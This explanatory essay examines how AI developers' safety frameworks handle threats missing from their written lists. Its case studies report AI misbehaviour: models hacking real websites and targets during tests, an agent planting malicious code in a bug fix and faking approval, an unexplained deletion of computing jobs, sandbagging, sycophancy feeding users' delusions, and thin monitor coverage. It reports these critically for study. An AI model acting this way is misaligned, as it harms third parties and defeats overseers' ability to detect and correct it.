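# How AI safety frameworks can handle threat models that nobody has yet written down

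## Safety frameworks, threat models and kinds of unknown risk

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve published by December 2025.

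Most of these documents are based on a short list of threats. For each threat, the developer keeps a threat model, which is a written account of who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and with what result. The threats METR found most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The list is deliberately short. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that frameworks suit dangers that are severe, sudden or irreversible, that advanced AI makes worse, and that have a credible path to extreme harm. An unlisted threat is a failure mode or path to harm that appears in none of a framework's threat models.

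### How a listed threat moves through a framework

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a process that starts with a decision the developer has to make, such as whether to release a model. The developer picks the threat models that bear on that decision, works out which abilities a model would need for the harm to happen, and sets the level at which each ability becomes dangerous. Crossing that level, called the capability threshold, triggers stronger safeguards.

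One listed threat, cyberattack in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. The threat model describes an AI system that can find and exploit flaws in all kinds of software, so that a single actor could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. A model reaches the first of two thresholds, "High", if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. At that level OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well.

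On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It slowed development (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) and kept testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. When experts set it against a hardened browser, it built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

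The safeguards had to cover both malicious people using the model and the model itself taking actions nobody authorised. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added monitors that can stop suspicious activity, and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with a *Safety overview* (2026), just under four weeks after the first warning.

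The entry was still incomplete. In the April 2025 text, the Critical row contains no safeguards, only an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified some. In 2026, the company reported a partial halt, with smaller-scale work continuing under stricter controls. Even so, the row gave engineers something to test for and outsiders a written commitment to hold the company to.

### A threat with no entry

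If a framework doesn't list a threat model, nobody designs a test for it, because nobody has described the ability to look for. Without a test, no score can cross a threshold, so no safeguard is required. The developer may still act on its own judgement, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, explain why a missing threat model affects the whole risk management process. They propose that developers set thresholds in pairs, so that if a measured sign of danger reaches one level, a measured sign of protection must reach another. Developers link the two levels using a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an ability turns into harm, and a stated risk tolerance (their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure). Without the risk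 model, developers can't determine how much protection a given ability calls for.

Companies' frameworks cover different threats. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, while METR's comparison shows no such entry for OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, has a section for each of four categories: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two levels of chemical and biological weapons. The four categories don't include cyberattacks, the threat that held up Astra. Anthropic addresses other dangers in its usage policy and in the reports it issues with each model. The same ability can therefore trigger a formal sequence of steps at one developer and be handled under general policy at another.

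Researchers recognised the difficulty of anticipating every threat before the first safety framework existed. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues argued for testing models for dangerous abilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, but listed "unknown threat models" among the limitations of such testing: "It is difficult to anticipate all the different plausible pathways to extreme risk." They expected the difficulty to be greatest with highly capable models, which could find creative strategies of their own. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues quote this passage in *Dark Speculation* (2025) and argue that anticipating every pathway will be impossible, not just difficult. If they are right, developers cannot finish the list of threats through more effort, and need to put some of that effort into protections that work without a list.

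### Four ways to be missing from the list

A threat can be unlisted because nobody has imagined it. Nobody can give a current example, but Shevlane and colleagues offer a past case of an unnoticed ability. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step. Nobody could have designed a test for this ability before thinking of it. Better paperwork does not help with such threats, so the remedies are to search models without a fixed list of harms in mind and to keep some safeguards that do not depend on knowing what will go wrong.

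Other threats have been described but are not yet tracked. OpenAI's framework lists some of these in a second table, for abilities the company is still studying. One is autonomous replication, meaning that a model survives, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources on its own. OpenAI plans to make this a tracked category, but the table gives no date. Magic, a smaller developer, already includes autonomous replication among its covered threats, so the delay is plainly not due to a failure to imagine the threat. Work on measurement would help, as would a deadline or a trigger for moving a threat from the study table to the tracked one.

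Developers also leave out some threats they have considered. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, stating that such risks did not fit the criteria for inclusion. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle them by other means, including limits on political campaigning with its tools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, and pointed to the company's own earlier Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their natural interest. Searching for more threats would not help in a case like this, because everyone involved already knows about the threat. Instead, the developer needs to put its reasons on the record, and someone outside the company needs the standing to reopen the question. Outside pressure can have an effect.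 For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

The hardest case to notice is a threat listed with the wrong mechanism. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, which lets newer models take in very large amounts of text in a single session. An older threat model for biological weapons might assume that the danger lies in what a model learned in training, but with long context a user can supply the missing knowledge during the session. A test of what the model can recall would then give false reassurance, and the entry for that threat would look complete. The remedy is to recheck the steps of the threat model whenever AI models change, which is possible only if somebody wrote the steps down. Some frameworks omit them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),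 for example, gave one company 10% for its published risk models because its framework named the domains of risk but described no causal path within them.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty

Economists have older terms for some kinds of unknown risk. In the strict sense, risk means that the possible events and their probabilities are known. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished it from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. John Kay and Mervyn King (2020) use "radical uncertainty" for cases where nobody can even list the relevant events.

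Carpenter and colleagues show the difference with a simple formula from insurance. Total losses over a period of *t* years are

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where *N(t)* is the number of harmful events in that time and each *Z* is the cost of one of them. With house fires, an insurer knows from long records how often they happen and roughly what they cost. That is risk. With a new drug that might damage the liver, doctors know very well what liver damage looks like and what it costs. The rate is the unknown, and clinical trials exist to measure it. With advanced AI, the analyst may not know what the formula should be counting. Collecting more data on past events does not fix this, and may even mislead, through what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem: people take the worst thing on record for the worst thing that can happen.

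Only some unlisted threats involve radical uncertainty. People can describe autonomous replication and mass persuasion, so these threats involve at most Knightian uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown. When a framework identifies the right outcome but the wrong mechanism, the uncertainty falls somewhere in between. A developer would be mistaken to call a threat unforeseeable when its own documents already describe it.

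### How an insurer works

Insurers have to commit money based on their answers to such questions. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $200,000, against fire, and one house in a thousand burns down each year. It should expect ten fires and $2 million in claims a year, or $200 per house. It charges each owner a premium of, say, $260, and the extra $60 pays for staff, expenses and profit. Some claims from December's fires will still be unsettled at the end of the year, so it sets aside a reserve, which is money for claims it expects to pay on cover already sold.

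In a terrible year, twenty houses burn. If fires strike independently, a year that bad or worse comes about once in three centuries. Claims then total $4 million against $2.6 million in premiums, and the insurer covers the shortfall from its capital, the money it holds beyond its reserves to survive losses worse than expected. Finally, the insurer uses exclusions to avoid covering some causes of loss at all. War is a common exclusion because it could burn thousands of the houses at once.

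This works well for fire insurance but much less well for liability insurance, which pays when a policyholder has injured somebody else. The insurer fixes the premium today, but the injury and its cause may take decades to discover. Asbestos is the standard example. Diseases from the fibres commonly appear several decades after a worker breathes them in, and claims were made on old policies whose premiums had not allowed for losses on that scale. The insurer had covered causes it did not know about. It cannot charge its past customers more, so it has to pay any shortfall from reserves or capital.

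The wording of an insurance policy determines who bears the risk of unforeseen losses. A named-perils policy pays only for listed causes of loss, such as fire, lightning or theft, while an all-risks policy pays for any cause the insurer has not excluded. If something happens that neither side had thought of, the owner bears the loss under named perils and the insurer bears it under all risks. The burden of proof generally shifts too. Under named perils the owner has to show that a listed cause did the damage, whereas under all risks the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies.

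A safety framework resembles a named-perils insurance policy in that the developer commits to respond only to the threats on its list. The comparison is imperfect because a policy pays out after the damage, while a framework is meant to prevent it. The buyer of a named-perils policy can also read the list and pay for wider cover, whereas most of the people an AI failure might harm have not agreed to any terms.

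Campos and colleagues come close to all-risks drafting for AI with their rule that developers should leave out a known risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should justify the omission in writing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes partway. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, where earlier versions relied on fixed safety levels, but the thresholds still form a list. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. By late September it wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about the risk of the whole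 activity. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes the argument hard to complete.

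## How developers choose which threats to write down

Before a developer gives a threat its own tests and thresholds, it checks the threat against inclusion criteria. OpenAI publishes the most explicit set. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a threat only if it is:

- plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the ability to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow a test whose results closely follow the danger;
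- severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage;
- net new: people could not cause the harm on that scale, or that cheaply, with the tools they had before frontier AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a threat has to pass all five tests, which narrows the list considerably. For example, if doctors who rely on AI slowly lose skills they could still relearn, the harm fails the last test even if it affects millions of patients.

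Anthropic weighs several factors without setting fixed thresholds. In an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report, it puts expected damage first, meaning the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. It sometimes estimates this roughly and sometimes reasons informally. It also looks for a clear role for AI and compares each scenario with history, giving lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or minor unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change that. Finally, it considers whether work on one threat would help with others and how hard it would be to get early warning.

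Anthropic's early-warning criterion treats a threat being hard to see coming as a reason to put more into prevention, whereas OpenAI's measurability test keeps a threat off the tracked list if there is no good way to measure it. The comparison with history, however, puts new threats at a disadvantage because it gives more weight to threats that have already done damage, which is the Lucretius problem again.

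Google DeepMind has no such checklist. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to follow one. Most of its exclusions come from requiring that a path be foreseeable. Even so, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve developers by the non-profit SaferAI, found that only Google DeepMind covered all four of the domains the researchers suggested: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and automated machine-learning research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Both companies had access to much the same research on persuasion, so the difference probably comes from their criteria.

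### What the "measurable" test leaves out

Sandbagging means doing badly on a test on purpose. To track it, OpenAI would need an evaluation that closely follows the danger, but a model that sandbags well can also hide that it is sandbagging, so the better it gets at this, the less its score means. OpenAI therefore keeps sandbagging among its Research Categories, the table for threats it is still studying, along with autonomous replication and attempts to get around safeguards. This is awkward because a low score on a test for a tracked threat, such as hacking, is reassuring only if the model was trying.

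Threats that nobody can describe are even harder to get onto the list. Suppose engineers notice that AI agents working for unrelated customers have started leaving instructions for one another in shared code libraries. Nobody knows what harm might follow, so there is no causal path and the threat isn't yet "plausible". Nobody knows which ability to test either, so it isn't measurable, and nobody can estimate how severe it would be. The behaviour initially fails three of the five tests, but none of those failures is evidence that it is harmless. Somebody has to work out most of the threat model before the behaviour can go on the list.

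If OpenAI set a threshold with no test behind it, nobody could tell when a model had crossed it, and the company could defend almost any decision. That is a reason to be careful with thresholds, but a developer can still take on other duties towards a threat it can't measure yet, such as putting a named person in charge of it, setting a deadline for developing a test, or keeping models out of settings where the behaviour would do the most damage. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and tests for its Research Categories. It has set no thresholds for them, so no finding automatically obliges it to add safeguards.

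### What became of the "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, had five elements, one of which was a search for "unknown unknowns", or threats outside its list of tracked risks. The company accepted that this list was almost certainly incomplete. It promised to keep identifying and analysing new categories of catastrophic risk as they emerged, and planned to follow outside research and watch for misuse that might point to one.

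That element is missing from the 2025 version. OpenAI presented the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In place of the search, the company now has the Research Categories and a general risk assessment that draws on its own research and outside advice. Both are useful, but every entry in the Research Categories is a threat that somebody has already named. SaferAI's researchers scored the 2025 version and found no commitment to look for unnamed threats, at OpenAI or anywhere else. OpenAI may still do some of this work without having promised to.

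OpenAI may yet restore the promise, since it was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 1 September, it was still applying the April 2025 text to Astra. It is also unclear who would do the searching. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

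Anthropic tried a different approach in 2023. Its first policy included a threshold for autonomous replication because, according to the changelog in later versions, the company wanted some threshold in place while it developed "a better sense of potential threats". This was reasonable, since many dangers nobody has described would require a model that can act on its own for long periods, and a limit on autonomy could guard against several of them at once. But it is hard to know where to set that limit. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the level it had chosen did not call for stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing.

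In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks". It instead required an argument that each model was still far enough from the thresholds. This gave evaluators more freedom in how they tested, but the thresholds still came from the list.

### Getting onto the list, and who decides

By July 2026, Anthropic had revised its February policy four times. Version 3.4 still lists four threats, though Anthropic has renamed sabotage "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Anthropic can add a threat by changing the policy or by including the threat in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, can propose policy changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body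 that elects most of the directors. Risk Reports must cover at least the threats on the policy's list, but staff can add others, and the chief executive and the officer give the reports final approval.

Each report must include Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats, so outsiders can see the reasoning and object to it. The report does not have to include a search for threats beyond the list. Outside review of the whole report is required only if Anthropic has both crossed its threshold for automated research and removed information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can ask for a review at other times, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

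At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and makes recommendations, leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board supervises. Outside experts and governments can give advice but can't add a threat to the list. Google DeepMind has put less about governance in writing, and SaferAI's researchers scored it 12% in that area, against 35% for OpenAI and 49% for Anthropic. They also found that its framework relies more on discretionary wording than Meta's. At all three companies, the people who decide whether to add a threat work for, or answer to, the company that would pay for the safeguards.

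Developers also revise existing entries. In version 3.0, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In version 3.3, Anthropic (2026) revised this "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now covers models that can substitute for scarce human experts, and includes weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The revision therefore lowered the level of damage required but specified only one way a model could contribute to it. Mowshowitz thinks this is a sensible main scenario but worries that Anthropic will look only for that one.

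The sabotage entry also narrowed in another way. In February, the threat model included AI systems that cause catastrophe through innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings. Mowshowitz points out that by August, Anthropic's analysis explicitly excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. Yet the August report describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently by mistake. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post about the report on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic could not confirm the deletion was a mistake because it had no monitoring record to check.

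The same company may keep several lists of threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the threat models in the August Risk Report, which do not include cyberattacks. Cyberattacks do appear in the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with Californian law, and in the legislation that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, which would require developers to test for them. Similarly, OpenAI includes harmful manipulation and loss of control in its legal compliance framework. A gap in the main framework therefore shows which commitments a threat will trigger, but does not show that the company thinks the threat unimportant.

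Those commitments have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still publishes an analysis and plans safeguards for each threat on the list, but it no longer makes the same promise to pause.

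### Twelve frameworks, scored

The SaferAI study, the most detailed comparison of what developers have committed to, scores twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which are risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention it, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% as the commitment becomes fuller. "We may consider" scores less than "we will". One researcher made the first pass on three of the groups, a second scored governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

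Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored between 0 and 10% for having a process to identify unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no developer described a process designed to find them. No developer scored above 10% for feeding the results of red-teaming back into its threat models, so there is no set process for adding a risk that testers find by chance.

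Copying other developers would do little to close this gap, unlike most of the others in the study. The researchers calculated that a developer could score 54% overall by adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion, but the industry's best score on unknown risks is 10%.

The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They assessed only frameworks, not model reports, research papers or internal practice. Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because the researchers could not establish whether the practice had continued. A developer that scores zero has promised nothing, but it may still be doing a great deal. A developer can also earn a high score with a promise it breaks or a badly designed process. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, and its standard comes from the risk management framework by Campos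 and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the study. SaferAI helped to write the G42 framework, which came third. These limits do little to weaken the finding on unknown risks, where all twelve developers, including G42, are at the bottom of the scale.

In *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code agree to always consider four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and to work through a structured process to identify others. Even a good fixed list covers only the first of these commitments.

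The institute's wider AI Safety Index and the SaferAI study rank some companies differently. The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI put Meta marginally ahead, at 21% to 20%. SaferAI's researchers say this is because the index gives credit for safety research and model reports, where Google DeepMind does well, while their own study gives credit for firm written commitments. A reader needs both kinds of evidence to judge what a company will do about an unlisted threat, and neither project can observe what happens inside the company.

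### Mines, and the case for a short list

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, compares following these frameworks to walking through a minefield and avoiding only the mines you can detect. MIRI objects that a list built from detectable threats will miss others, which is hard to dispute given the criteria for choosing them. It also objects that avoiding the listed threats gives people the confidence to keep developing more powerful AI.

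Suppose a developer's models pose 100 units of risk, half from listed threats and half from unlisted ones, and its safeguards remove 90% of the listed half but none of the unlisted half. That leaves 55 units, 50 of them from unlisted threats. The safeguards have still cut the total risk by 45%, so MIRI's objection does not show that frameworks are useless. But someone who looked only at the listed threats would put the remaining risk at 5 units instead of 55.

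Anthropic came close to this mistake in February 2026. In its first Risk Report, it judged the risk low for each of its priority threats and, "with this in mind", concluded that continuing to develop and deploy AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. It added a caveat about AI speeding up its own development, but the conclusion still depends on the total risk. The ratings cover only the listed threats, so the total is low only if the risk from unlisted threats is also small. The August report states this assumption explicitly, at least for misalignment, by including "threat modeling is sufficient" among the numbered claims in its argument. That is an improvement because critics can now challenge the claim directly, as Mowshowitz does.

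Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, has a more basic defence of leaving threats out. It excludes autonomy and self-replication because research on them is immature and, in its words, "often lacking clear theoretical threat models or developed empirical methods". This is partly reasonable, because a company can't prepare for every speculative scenario, and an arbitrary threshold may take staff away from dangers they understand. But the same argument would exclude any new threat at the stage when preparing for it takes the least effort. It is also circular if every developer adopts it, because developers are among the few organisations able to do the missing research. Some methods also existed already. By 2024 Anthropic was running autonomy tests built from tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Cohere would have a much better case if it tested its own models and showed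 that they were nowhere near able to replicate themselves, because the state of the literature is weak evidence of what those models can do.

Anthropic's case for a short list is stronger. It believes concentrating on a few risks produces robust and "often partially generalizable" safeguards, and that spreading its staff over many more risks would produce worse ones. If that is right, work on listed threats also protects against some unlisted ones. In the example above, if the same safeguards removed half of the unlisted risk, the total would fall to 30 units instead of 55, with unlisted threats still accounting for 25 of the 30.

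Some safeguards protect against threats that nobody has written down better than others do. Controls against model theft protect against anything a thief might do with the model, including things nobody has thought of. Monitoring the actions of AI agents inside the company can catch behaviour that nobody predicted. Filters that screen conversations for biological weapons help less, because they look for a particular subject. Anthropic notes in the February report that its monitoring for specific kinds of misuse does not target sabotage by its own models.

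General safeguards also need to run in the right places. A monitor can in principle catch an unlisted threat, but only in the traffic it checks. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity testing. According to ai.rud.is, those incidents all happened on a part of Anthropic's systems where the monitor sampled only 0.2% of the traffic.

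Anthropic's analysis of misalignment goes through eight specific pathways to disaster and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz thinks this is good evidence about other pathways only if the eight work like a held-out test set, the data a machine-learning researcher keeps back during training to check a model afterwards. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, success on them is little evidence that the safeguards would stop a ninth. A developer could test whether its safeguards generalise by giving one team a set of threats, keeping it from the people who build the safeguards, and then measuring how many the finished safeguards stop.

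Anthropic's policy did not list cyberattacks, so in 2026 they became an unplanned test of how the company handles unlisted threats. Anthropic noticed a model's jump in hacking ability before release and held the model back until stronger safeguards were in place. But only a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI, revealed that its models had hacked real websites during testing.

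## Threats that appeared outside the written models

Three well-documented problems from 2025 and 2026 were not on developers' lists of threats: a jump in the hacking ability of an Anthropic model, a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, and the discovery that training a model on one narrow flaw can make it behave badly in general. They differ in how much people knew beforehand, who noticed first, and how long the developer took to act and to change its framework.

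### Claude Mythos Preview

Researchers had been writing about AI-assisted hacking for years before 2026, and OpenAI had tracked it since its first draft framework in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed "Cyber Operations" as the only entry on a watch list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. This covered finding new chains of zero-days, writing complex malware and running large break-ins that are hard to detect. Anthropic set no threshold, partly because it didn't yet know where to put one and partly because the same abilities might help defenders. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider giving access in tiers or phases.

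Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a light revision of that rewrite, contains neither a cyber threshold nor a watch list. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version of the model on the day the rewrite took effect.

Anthropic already suspected the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model's hacking ability became clear in the testing that followed, when it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

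Standard tests were of little use by then. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, on all ten attempts, so the test couldn't measure how far its ability went beyond them. Tests on real software were more informative. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made this into a formal test of 250 trials, in which Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws. It could use four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so it was easier than attacking a real user's browser.

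Outside testers found a similar jump. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, though the network had weak security and no active defenders. The model failed on a simulated industrial control network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It set up Project Glasswing so that organisations that maintain important software could use the model for defensive security work. Monitors look for misuse but don't block it, because vetted defenders often need to do things a filter would stop, such as building an attack to prove that a flaw is real.

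A footnote in the system card states that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card assesses the four listed threats and concludes that catastrophic risk remains low, so that assessment alone gave no reason to withhold the model. Anthropic used tiered access on its own judgement, six weeks after dropping its promise to consider it.

In June, Anthropic released a later model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to invited users.

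Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from 8 July, was the third revision since the announcement and still had no cyber threshold. The August Risk Report did not rate cyber either, although hacking was the biggest cause of change in the document, according to ai.rud.is.

Anthropic's definitions partly explain the gap. In the policy, "catastrophic risk" refers to harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The threshold in its separate framework for legal compliance is much lower, and covers harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A serious cyberattack could easily meet the second definition without meeting the first. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this is an argument for leaving cyber out, but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with it. His view is persuasive, since Anthropic itself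 thought the danger serious enough to keep its best model off the market.

Models also attacked real targets during tests, a form of hacking that the old watch list had not spelled out. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access. ai.rud.is reports that models took 19 actions against real targets across ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide a malicious program in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to fake approval for the change. The website hacks that Anthropic found in its own tests were similar. According to Mowshowitz, there were three, in an evaluation that had unintentionally given models internet access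 141,006 times.

The Risk Report had no cyber entry, so Anthropic counted the institute's findings as evidence about misalignment. Those findings were the main reason Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, although it thought its formal argument probably still supported the lower rating. A report can therefore count some of the evidence about an unlisted threat under a related entry, but only the part that fits. The misalignment entry covers models that act on their own, so the Risk Report's ratings still don't cover criminals who use a model to hack.

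OpenAI's framework did list cyber threats, yet the company handled Astra much as Anthropic had handled Mythos Preview, with extra monitoring and limited access. The main difference was that outsiders could compare OpenAI's conclusion with a written standard. Listing the threat did not prevent a series of failures at OpenAI that, according to Mowshowitz, led up to the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

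### GPT-4o and users' delusions

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the behaviour in five leading AI assistants and traced it partly to training on human ratings, since people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. That year, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. OpenAI's published guidelines already told its models not to flatter users, but its Preparedness Framework did not cover sycophancy.

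On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and endorsed users' anger and doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

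Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and people in trials with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model at length reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were more about changes in tone and style, and they didn't call the problem sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concerns or ruled them out. It launched the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

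The testers had only an impression to set against two sets of good numbers, one of which was misleading. Flattery tends to raise a model's score in a trial that measures whether users like it, so the result that persuaded OpenAI to launch may have come from the flattery.

Users posted examples online within days, which led OpenAI to adjust the model's instructions on 27 April and begin withdrawing the update the next day. OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat personality and reliability problems as grounds for stopping a launch, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In August 2025 it published sycophancy scores in the GPT-5 system card. On the main test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052.

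The problem continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. From June 2025, the *New York Times* and other newspapers reported on people whose delusions had grown over weeks of conversation with chatbots. Over about 300 hours with ChatGPT, one man came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary branch of mathematics. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models that summer, Anthropic found that models from both companies sometimes went along with the delusions of simulated users.

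News reports can't establish how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions, because some of the people they describe might have become ill anyway. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be around 560,000 of the about 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the time. The estimate includes signs from any cause. But if ChatGPT gravely harmed even one in a hundred of these people, the total would be 5,600, which is on the scale that OpenAI's framework treats as severe. The threat is therefore not clearly too small for the framework.

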